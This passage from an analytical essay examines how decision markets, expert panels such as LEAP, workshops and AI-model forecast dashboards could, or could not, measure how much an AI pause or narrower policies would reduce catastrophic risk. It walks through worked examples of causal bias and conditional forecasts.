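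Specifying the order of events solves part of the problem. If the question counts only catastrophes that begin after the pause takes effect, a catastrophe cannot have caused the pause. Dynomight points out that a hidden common cause can remain. In the example of alarming and calm worlds, the forecasts would still be 14.4% and 13.5% even if every catastrophe came years after the decision.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest a more elaborate form of surprise: find an accident that changes the chance of the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose that a procedural accident in a legislature would raise the chance of a pause by ten percentage points in both alarming and calm worlds. In the example, the chance of a pause would go from 18% to 28%, and the overall risk from 13.7% to 13.2%. Dividing the change in risk by the change in the chance of a pause gives

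(13.2% − 13.7%) / (28% − 18%) = −0.5 / 10 = −5 percentage points for a whole pause,

which is the true effect. Wolfers and Zitzewitz used real accidents of this kind to study how George W. Bush's re-election in 2004 affected US share prices. Commentators who compared his chances with share prices over the year inferred that his victory would raise prices by about 20%. On election night, misleading exit polls lowered his chances and the actual count then raised them, and the movements in share prices implied an effect of only 2.5% to 4%. For a pause, the weak point is the division. A forecaster who misjudged the overall risk by half a point could put the effect at zero or at ten points, and few people can forecast catastrophe that precisely. A suitable accident is also hard to find, since most events that would change a legislature's mind about AI have something to do with AI.

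Forecasters could instead condition on the background as well as the pause. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute think a causal forecast could be built from many conditional ones. In the example, a forecaster would estimate the risk with and without a pause in an alarming world, then do the same for a calm world. Weighting the alarming world's estimates by 40% and the calm world's by 60% gives the correct risks of 10% with a pause and 15% without one. Real cases have more variables, and ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations. That is too many forecasts to ask of people, but Alexander notes that an AI model could supply them at a modest cost. At least one company does something similar.

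Alexander adds that there are no studies of how well this works, although the institute is testing AI models on a strategy game that can be replayed with one decision changed. In an earlier test, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and branching relies on conditional answers throughout. Choosing the variables is also difficult. Dynomight, who dislikes the approach, explains that the variables must include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and nothing that the decision influences. If an organiser leaves out a secret warning that would lead governments to pause, the bias remains. If she includes the amount of safety research done during the pause, she compares worlds with equal amounts of it, so her estimate leaves out one of the main benefits a pause might have.

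In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander proposes a market that would remove the need to list the variables. Traders would bet today on what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. By then everyone would know whether the world was alarming or calm, so the prices with and without a pause would be 20% and 30% in the first case, or 3.33% and 5% in the second. Today's bets on those later prices would average 10% and 15%. As he acknowledges, the bias returns if decision makers know something on the last day that traders do not. An election has a fixed date, but governments might decide on a pause in an unannounced closed meeting.

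The most reliable remedy is to decide by lottery, because a random decision carries no information about the world. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the decision maker refunds all bets and does as she likes. On 20, the bets stand and a coin flip determines the decision. Traders then bet only on cases where chance decides, and in the example their prices would be 10% with a pause and 15% without. The refunds are essential because if governments decided 5% of cases by coin flip but all the bets stood, the conditional forecasts would be 13.9% with a pause and 13.6% without, and the pause would still look harmful. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes this objection to small lotteries in general.

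Hanson prefers a lottery that would randomly reject about 5% of the changes a government would otherwise make. In the example, the forecast risk of catastrophe would be 21.7% if the lottery cancelled a pause and 14.4% if the pause went ahead. This comparison correctly shows that a pause cuts the risk by a third, but it covers only worlds where governments want a pause.

Any such lottery has drawbacks. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, proved that when forecasts guide a decision, a market can reward honest forecasting in all cases only if every option has some chance of being taken. Otherwise a forecaster, who earns nothing for accuracy about an option that nobody takes, may lie to steer the decision towards the option on which she expects to earn most. To keep her honest, the market must pay more for forecasts about unlikely options. In the simplest version,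 forecasts about an option with a 1% chance earn 100 times the normal payment, so giving an option a smaller chance exposes the organiser to a larger possible loss. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) stresses another drawback, that the decision maker must sometimes take an option that the forecasts show to be worse.

Companies that make many small decisions might accept these drawbacks. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* argues that leaving one decision in a thousand to chance would be enough, and a commenter suggests running a thousand markets at once and letting only one stand. Another commenter objects that the method works only for decision makers who agree to it. A worldwide pause is a single decision, and governments would have to let a coin flip determine whether to stop an industry, even if they believed it was about to cause a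 catastrophe.

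## Forecasts that depend on how fast AI advances

Questions about the speed of AI progress are easier to answer than questions about a pause, and far more people have answered them. The largest source of these forecasts is LEAP, an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer new questions every month and explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

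Panellists can win prizes for accuracy. The institute scores probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting what she believes, but carelessness about very rare events barely worsens her expected score. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.08% and she answers 1%, her expected penalty rises by (0.01 − 0.0008)², or about 0.00008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasts of catastrophe therefore depend much more on the panellists' conscientiousness than on the prizes.

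### Risk under slow and rapid progress

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. They answered for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

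The table gives the experts' median forecasts. For 2030 and 2050, it also gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the same experts when the institute specified no scenario.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario specified | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
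| 2100 | 2% | – | 10% | 5 | 8 |

At such low probabilities, the ratio of cumulative hazards is almost the same as the ratio of probabilities (12.6, 5.1 and 5.2). Each ratio compares two medians, so it doesn't measure how much a typical panellist's own answer changed between scenarios.

Optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference mainly to faster progress leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller incidents to frighten governments into imposing protective rules before that could happen.

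The experts' forecasts of ordinary harm depended much less on how fast AI advances. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, an increase of 52%. Fraudsters can already do a great deal with existing AI, so much of that harm would presumably continue even if development paused.

The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. Their median for 2100 was 15% with rapid progress, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%, and other causes again account for about 5%. This arithmetic with medians is rough, but it suggests that experts don't expect rapid AI progress to prevent many pandemics or nuclear wars. If they did, the risk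 from other causes should be clearly lower with rapid progress than with slow progress. However, some panellists thought AI would become entangled with every path to catastrophe, so they may have counted a war that AI helped to start as an AI catastrophe.

### Slow progress without a pause

The forecast risk in the table is four fifths lower if AI progress is slow, but the question does not mention deliberate restraint. Progress could be slow because investors lose patience, chips run short, the technology turns out to be harder than people thought, or governments impose a pause. Panellists need not have had a pause in mind, so the difference is not a forecast of how much deliberately slowing AI down would cut the risk.

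The figures for 2100 suggest that many of the experts imagined AI staying difficult to develop in the slow world. The scenarios describe progress only up to the end of 2030, so AI could speed up after that. If slow progress merely delayed events by ten years, the risk in the slow world by 2100 would roughly equal the risk in the rapid world by 2090. That would be about 9% if risk rises steadily between the dates in the table, but the experts' median for the slow world was 2%. On the same assumption, the rapid world passes 2% in about 2035, so delay alone would explain the experts' median only if a few slow years before 2030 postponed the danger by about 65 years.

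Such a large effect has two plausible explanations. The experts may believe that a few extra years of preparation make AI permanently much safer, in which case a pause could have a similar benefit. Or they may take slow progress in the 2020s as evidence that progress will remain slow for decades. A pause would not be evidence of this, since it would not make the technology any harder to develop. The written reasons support the first explanation, because they concern time to adapt, but time to adapt seems unlikely to account for all 65 years.

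A made-up example shows how little the 2% reveals about a pause. Suppose a panellist thinks that nine in ten slow worlds are slow because the technology is hard, and that the risk by 2100 in those worlds is 1.5%. In the tenth, governments restrain a technology that would otherwise have advanced rapidly, and the risk is 6.5%. Her forecast for slow progress is

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 6.5% = 2%.

If one panellist puts the risk under unrestrained rapid progress at 10%, restraint lowers it only to 6.5%. Another panellist, who also arrives at 2% but thinks restraint works extremely well, might put the risk at 2.1% where the technology is hard and 1.1% where governments restrain it.

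It is reasonable to think that catastrophe is either more or less likely when a ban slows AI than when technical difficulty does. Anyone who breaks a ban could reach the dangerous stage, while nobody can get there by cheating if the technology itself is hard. But governments that have managed to enforce a ban have shown that they can cooperate, and they know what they are preparing for.

The scenarios also describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Murphy and colleagues told panellists that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from doing everything it was capable of. Governments could therefore restrict the use of AI heavily in the rapid scenario and not at all in the slow one.

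### The slow scenario and AI in December 2026

Even in the slow scenario, by the end of 2030 AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can book a family holiday from a few prompts. In some homes a robot can unload the dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. But AI "rarely" finds novel and workable solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. A capability counts only if the AI costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable.

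*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) argued that respondents had to choose among three scenarios, and that even the slowest described something close to human-level AI. The lack of an option for stagnation might have pushed their expectations upwards. In a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand. One of the report's authors replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so a world with less progress would still count as slow. He added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

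As of December 2026, AI has clearly passed the slow scenario in mental work. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some famous open problems in mathematics, which doesn't fit well with the slow scenario, where it rarely solves difficult problems.

Measurements from earlier in the year also suggested that AI was advancing quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a test of the longest software task that AI can complete at least 80% of the time. The test is run by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The best result was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours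 and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), most forecasters, including experts, have underestimated recent progress.

Robots are the exception. Bouchard pointed out in December 2025 that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, later than in the slow scenario.

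A pause that began now would therefore leave the world with AI that is better at research and software than in the slow scenario, though perhaps worse at housework. Research and software skills probably matter more for catastrophic risk, because people could use them to design weapons, break into computer systems or build stronger AI. The 2% estimate for a slow world is based on weaker AI than a pause would preserve, and that alone might make it too low for a pause.

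The panellists answered in May and June, however, and by then some of them must have thought that AI had already reached the slow level. To them, slow progress up to 2030 would have meant almost no progress for four years. Murphy and colleagues had described the scenario in similar terms, as a plateau close to current levels. AI's abilities would then follow much the same path as under a pause, which makes the forecast seem more relevant, but a plateau that arrived while companies were spending enormous sums to avoid it would also be strong evidence that their methods had stopped working. The closer the slow scenario comes to a standstill, the more reason a panellist who assumes it has to conclude that AI is hard to improve, whereas a pause would give her no reason to think so.

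### What other panellists will say

Another criticism concerned how the institute asked about the likelihood of the scenarios. In the first wave, it asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The first version of the report presented these figures as the probabilities of those scenarios.

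A predicted share of votes is not a probability, as titotal explained. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it does not, because people will disagree about what they have seen. The share of votes she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

If the report presents this as her probability of rapid progress, it overstates that probability by more than half. A person who thinks rapid progress is unlikely but has little confidence in the panel could give the same answer as a person who thinks it is likely. Respondents may also have misunderstood the question, which was three and a half pages long, including the scenarios. One superforecaster admitted answering as if it asked for a probability.

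The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It defended the question's design, saying that it can score a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. Its researchers also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings. That seems fair, since the error affected one of 18 questions, though that question was one of the few about AI progress in general. titotal recommended asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that the institute could score.

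The error does not affect the risk figures from Wave 9, which are estimates of the risk if a given scenario occurs, however likely that scenario is. It matters when combining those figures into an overall risk, which requires the probability of each scenario.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) later used the same three scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and did ask respondents for their own probabilities. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. Differences over the pace of AI progress explained less of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy than differences over what highly capable AI would do once it existed. Even assuming rapid progress, with AI better than people at most tasks, economists expected annual growth of only 3.5%. A respondent who thinks such AI would change the economy so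 little may well think it would not be very dangerous either.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

An earlier pilot survey about catastrophe-related risks showed the same pattern. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published the survey in August 2025. They asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting whether AI would make AI research much faster, and what would happen to the world if it did.

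The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for the same performance, effective compute grows fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

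Forecasters first gave the probability of such an acceleration, and then gave it again on the assumption that various pieces of evidence had appeared.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, most of the disagreement would disappear, nearly all of it because superforecasters would change their forecasts. Better-than-human scores on a set of day-long research tasks would change forecasts little, because many forecasters already expected them by 2027. The groups differed more over what to infer if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the expert forecasters would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain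 much more sceptical.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed about harm even when they assumed the same acceleration. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When both groups assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, their estimates rose by similar factors, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. None of the four events requires the death of a tenth of humanity, so these figures are not comparable with those from Wave 9.

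A government that prevented an acceleration would therefore reduce risk by far more percentage points according to the experts' estimates than according to the superforecasters'. The forecasters' written reasons help explain the gap. Experts mostly assumed that a threefold acceleration meant artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, that is, AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

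The survey was small, and METR calls its results only suggestive because some answers differed by several orders of magnitude and a few different participants could have changed the medians considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes how LEAP later asked the full panel about AI-driven research. The institute also asks AI models how the risks would change if capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected.

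All these questions compare the expected pace of AI progress with a faster one, or a slow world with a fast one. A forecaster who thinks that tripling the speed would double the risk has therefore not said how much risk she would expect if the speed fell to zero. A pause might still undo the harm of an acceleration if it stopped companies from using AI to automate their research.

### If human-level AI arrives later

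In some question series, forecasters estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in one period, then again if it arrives in a later one. When people who expect AGI soon also give high estimates of risk, the reason may only be that they are more worried about AI in general. Asking the same person about several periods avoids this problem.

The range of plausible dates for AGI is wide. Wave 8 of LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance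 by 2065.

A series of this kind can make late arrival look safer because it only covers risk up to a fixed year. Suppose AGI carries a constant hazard of 0.5% a year once it exists, whenever it arrives. If it arrives in 2039, the risk over the 61 years to 2100 is 1 − e^(−0.305), or 26%. If it arrives in 2065, the risk over the remaining 35 years is 16%, even though the later system is just as dangerous in each year of its existence. An organiser can avoid this by asking about the first 20 years after arrival.

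Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2039 and 8% if it arrives in 2065. She may not think that delaying AGI from 2039 to 2065 would reduce the risk.

A forecaster might give a lower risk for 2065 if she expects the world to be better prepared by then. Researchers would have had 26 more years to learn how to control AI, more people would have entered the field, and governments would have had longer to write rules. A delay could provide all of this, and in the best case it would lower the risk to 8%.

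But she might have chosen 8% because AGI that arrives in 2065 was probably difficult to build. Developers would have needed many separate advances, so dangerous abilities would have appeared gradually, with more warning. If a ban stopped developers who could have built AGI in 2039, they could build it very quickly once the ban ended, using chips that had improved for decades. If she thinks the later date is safer because development would be gradual, she would expect little benefit from the delay and could put the risk close to 20%, or even above it.

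A long delay could also give the lead to developers or governments that care less about safety than the present leaders do, which is a reason to doubt that delay would reduce the risk at all. A forecaster may already have allowed for this in her 8%, but a ban could make the problem worse if the careful developers obeyed it and the others did not.

An organiser could separate these beliefs by also asking forecasters how likely an existential catastrophe would be in the 20 years after AGI arrives if developers could have built it in 2039 but a worldwide ban prevented them until 2065. An answer near 8% would mean that the forecaster expects the extra time to reduce the risk, and an answer near 20% would mean that she expects time alone to reduce it very little.

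Her answer should also depend on when the ban begins, because some safety research requires studying powerful systems. If the ban began long before AGI, researchers would have many years with weak systems and then perhaps only a short time with strong ones before the dangerous stage. A ban just before AGI would let them study systems much closer to the ones they fear, but would leave less room for error if someone broke it.

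## Forecasts and surveys about specific limits on AI

A forecaster told only that AI advances slowly has to guess why. If the question names a restriction, she can consider what that restriction would prevent. Organisers have asked such questions about a few policies, most of them much narrower than a pause. Surveys of AI researchers come closer to a pause, but they cover which pace researchers would prefer, not how much safer that pace would make the world.

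### The AI Pathways workshop

In the spring of 2023, soon after the open letter that called for a six-month pause, Metaculus and the letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. About 20 people took part, including professional forecasters from Metaculus and experts on AI or AI policy. They looked for policies that would reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, and the experts identified developments that would make one scenario or another more likely. Small teams then forecast how policies would affect those developments.

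On average, only five or six people answered each question, so one or two different participants could have changed a median a lot. Metaculus published the medians with a warning that they had "low to moderate resilience".

The clearest comparison between worlds with and without a policy concerned programs such as Auto-GPT, which had just appeared. These programs use a "wrapper", ordinary software that lets a language model work through a long task by calling itself repeatedly. Participants considered whether a model might improve its own wrapper, then use the better wrapper to find further improvements, in a repeating process called recursive self-improvement. One remedy was to restrict APIs, which let software send requests to a model, so that a model could not call itself. Another was an export control that would forbid anyone in the United States to open-source a language model above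 a stated level of power.

| Policies in force | Chance of recursive self-improvement through wrappers |
|---|---|
| No API restrictions | 90% |
| API restrictions | 67% |
| At most one of the two policies | 90% |
| Both policies | 60% |

The fall from 90% to 67% is larger than it looks, because it roughly halves the cumulative hazard, from 2.30 to 1.11. But it is unclear which policy deserves the credit. The participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of existing by 2027, and gave both policies together a 5% chance. On those figures, five in every seven worlds with API restrictions also have the export control. If the 67% is an average over all seven, and x is the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone, then

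5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × x = 67%, so x ≈ 85%.

On this reading, API restrictions alone barely help, and most of the benefit requires the export control as well. Participants may instead have imagined API restrictions with no export control when they answered 67%. In that case, API restrictions alone achieve most of the reduction, and the export control takes off only another seven points. The published medians fit both readings, so a government that could pass only one of the two laws could not use them to choose between the two.

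Self-improvement is also only an intermediate step, so the figures do not measure how much either policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The workshop's median probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, was 2%. If every such catastrophe required this kind of self-improvement, and the policy changed nothing else, API restrictions would lower that risk from about 2% to about 1.5%. The reduction would be half a point for catastrophe, compared with 23 points for self-improvement, because the participants evidently thought that a program could improve its own wrapper without causing a catastrophe.

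The forecast is now mainly of historical interest. By July 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried instead about the automation of AI research, which leading companies believed they might be close to achieving. A company can automate research with its own model on its own computers, without a public API.

### How the workshop thought limits would come about

Workshop participants also estimated the chance of certain policies with and without a prior disaster. The median chance that the United States would limit the computing power used in training by 2025 was 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first and 10% otherwise. Participants repeatedly reasoned that a frightening incident would win support for proposals that had seemed too extreme. Governments happened to pause at the same rates in the alarming and calm worlds of the earlier example, where a helpful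 pause looked harmful.

However, "moderate catastrophe" covered any disaster, or series of disasters within 30 days, that led a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public, even if nobody died. The participants gave such an event an 80% chance by 2030, forty times their estimate for a global catastrophe. They therefore expected governments to receive a warning long before any much larger disaster, but thought a limit on computing power would probably not follow even then.

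Forecasters gave a 68% chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 if computing power were limited, compared with 51% without limits. The difference arose because limits would stop the leaders from pulling ahead by using more chips. Having more developers could make the race fiercer, but the group that studied the question agreed that the slower advance in capabilities would probably outweigh this.

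Those percentages seem inconsistent with another of the workshop's results. When participants estimated the number of developers at the forefront of transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution), the median was four and the upper quartile was seven. Anyone who accepted that distribution would put the chance of more than ten developers at 25% or less. The questions may have referred to different dates, and different small groups may have answered them. In either case, the workshop's medians do not together represent the view of one consistent forecaster.

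One of the four stories, "The Pause Perdures", describes a lasting pause. Terrorists use a GPT-5-level model to collect and fabricate blackmail material about politicians in several countries. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow, and the scandal leads governments to support a pause. The United States leads a treaty banning training runs above about 10^28 operations, and China joins to get access to chips. That limit is ten thousand times higher than the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

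Metaculus gave no probability for this story and no estimate of the risk of catastrophe if it came true. Such a conditional forecast would be hard to interpret, because the governments in the story have both been badly frightened and found a way to cooperate. Participants did give a 16% chance by 2030 to a much weaker treaty between the United States and China, which would only require each country to be open with the other about large training runs.

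### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, all built by OpenAI or Anthropic. Every week, the institute collects each model's probabilities, along with a short rationale and its main sources.

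The main advantage of AI models over a workshop is that they can make many forecasts without getting tired, as people do. A question about a policy requires at least two forecasts, one with the policy and one without, and the number multiplies with every additional date, level of harm or version of the policy. The models' forecasts cover periods from six months to the end of the century. They include deaths, AI-enabled disempowerment of humanity, and smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. For these smaller harms, the institute counts economic damage and illness as well as deaths, treating $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths.

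On 10 September 2026, the models put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The institute then made the 2030 forecast conditional on AI capabilities. Each model first predicted the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the institute uses to choose its four models, as of 10 March 2027. The median prediction was 176. Each model then assumed that the score would reach the 75th percentile of its own prediction, a level it gave AI a one-in-four chance of exceeding. The forecast risk by 2030 was then 1.42 times as high, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

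A rough calculation gives the other side of the comparison. The unconditional forecast is an average over high and low scores. If the half of futures with higher scores carries 1.42 times the average risk, the half with lower scores has to carry about 0.58 times the average:

0.5 × 1.42 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 1.

This calculation treats the 75th percentile as typical of the upper half, which is only approximately right. It suggests that the models' forecast of the risk by 2030 would be about 0.27% if progress over the six months were disappointing.

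Neither figure is a forecast about a pause. A pause that began in September would have kept the best score near its September level, an outcome to which the models probably gave a very low probability. Their forecasts of the risk if progress is moderately fast don't show what they would forecast if there were no progress. The period is also short. A March score affects the estimated risk over the following four years mainly as evidence of how fast AI is advancing. As with the slow and rapid scenarios, a low score caused by technical difficulty would be a different kind of evidence from one caused by a law.

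The institute's launch white paper includes preliminary forecasts that assume particular policy scenarios, and the project aims partly to study how policy affects catastrophic risk. In the test that Alexander describes, AI models did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so these forecasts need more caution than the unconditional ones. This is especially true if a scenario doesn't say why the policy was adopted, because the model may assume, as Claude Opus 5 did, that a disaster led to it.

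Taking the median of four models protects the result against one strange answer, but the result still depends on which four models are on the panel. For 2050, the median was 6%, the lowest forecast was 1.5% (Opus 5) and the highest was 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the middle two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. If a new model that agreed with Opus 5 had replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would have dropped by more than a third, to between 3% and 3.75%, even if the actual risk had not changed. Newer models will keep displacing older ones at the top of the index, so comparing each model with its own earlier forecasts is a better way to follow the risk over time.

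Taking the median also does not correct for any bias that all four models share. Kauk asked 241 models for the main cause of an existential catastrophe from AI, and 88% of the answers at default settings named loss of control over AI. Competitive pressure accounted for 10%, and malicious use for almost none. Newer models also give more similar estimates of the size of the risk. If the models on the dashboard also treat loss of control as the main cause, they will probably forecast a larger benefit from a policy that prevents companies from building stronger systems than from one that prevents criminals from misusing them.

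### Biological risk with and without safeguards

Human experts' most detailed forecasts of this kind are about the use of AI to make biological weapons, a danger that hardly came up in the AI models' responses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute describes it as the largest study of expert opinion on the subject. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again assuming AI had reached certain abilities, and again with safeguards in place.

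One of the abilities was to match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, an overview of the study, such abilities would raise the median expert's estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. The safeguards were mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and measures to prevent misuse of the models. With both in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

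| World in the question | Median expert's risk per year | Risk over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI has the stated abilities | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI has the stated abilities, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The last column is an illustration. It assumes a constant risk for ten years, but the experts forecast only a single year, and the risk would change over time. The column shows how quickly a small annual risk accumulates, which makes annual figures hard to compare with forecasts for 2050 or 2100. The outcome is also far less severe than a global catastrophe, which kills about 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths.

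The experts expected the safeguards to remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added (1.1 of 1.2 percentage points). Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs advice, materials and laboratory skill. A safeguarded model may refuse to give the advice, and a supplier that screens its orders may refuse to send the DNA. Each safeguard blocks a known step, and a biologist can judge how easily an attacker would get round it. Forecasters have no comparable list of steps for a superintelligent system escaping human control, so their estimates of how well a policy would prevent it are likely to vary much more.

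The experts were not asked to compare safeguards with a pause, but their forecasts allow a comparison. If the baseline describes a world in which AI never acquires the stated abilities, a pause that started early enough would keep the annual risk at 0.3%. That is only slightly lower than the 0.4% the experts expected if AI acquired the abilities and the two safeguards were added. A pause that started after AI acquired them would leave the dangerous models in use, so the risk would stay at 1.5% unless governments also withdrew those models or added safeguards.

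Judging by the experts' figures, the safeguards would work nearly as well against this danger as an early pause, and much better than a late one. An early pause may no longer be possible, since tests accompanying the study suggested that AI had already reached the virologists' standard in 2025. A late pause could still help by preventing models that are more dangerous than those in the question, or that can defeat the safeguards. The experts' estimate of 0.4% applies only to the abilities the institute specified.

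Governments might make DNA screening compulsory because somebody had already attempted an attack, which would bias the 0.4% figure in the same way as a forecast about a pause. The bias is probably smaller here because a legislature might pass a measure as modest as screening in an ordinary year, so experts can imagine it without also imagining an emergency.

Most expert panels on AI policy do not produce numbers that can be used this way. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which panellists can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The researchers asked 24 experts in the United States which legal and policy measures were most promising for reducing the probability of a catastrophe from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Their answers can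 help a government decide what to try first, but to learn how much of the risk the best measure would remove, it needs one probability with the measure and one without. MIT's panel of 272 experts gave its estimates "under current trajectories", which could serve as the forecast without a new measure.

### Which pace researchers prefer

AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 were asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

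| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more researchers wanted AI to speed up than to slow down, and most of those who wanted a slowdown wanted only a moderate one. The survey did not offer stopping as an answer. Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed two common objections to a pause: that careful developers would fall behind reckless ones, and that somebody would cheat. A researcher who thought slower progress was desirable but impossible to enforce could therefore have answered "somewhat slower" and still opposed every actual proposal.

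Opinion may have changed since then, because the 2026 survey that Sandle described found a majority for slowing or stopping frontier development. Three years of rapid progress probably made some difference, but part of the increase could come from the questions. The 2023 question was about global AI progress, so respondents who wanted only the most capable systems to advance more slowly had no way to say so. The 2026 result also combines support for slowing and stopping, two policies with very different consequences, so it can't be used to tell how many of these researchers wanted a complete halt.

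### Why a preference is not an estimate

Even if an overwhelming majority of researchers favored slowing down, that would not show how much they thought it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The 2023 survey provides good evidence that researchers can see a substantial risk without wanting much slower progress. In that survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, on the assumption that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Only 5% wanted much slower progress. If the researchers who answered the question about speed were typical of the whole sample, at least 33 of every 38 who gave a 10% or higher chance of such an outcome did not choose the slowest option.

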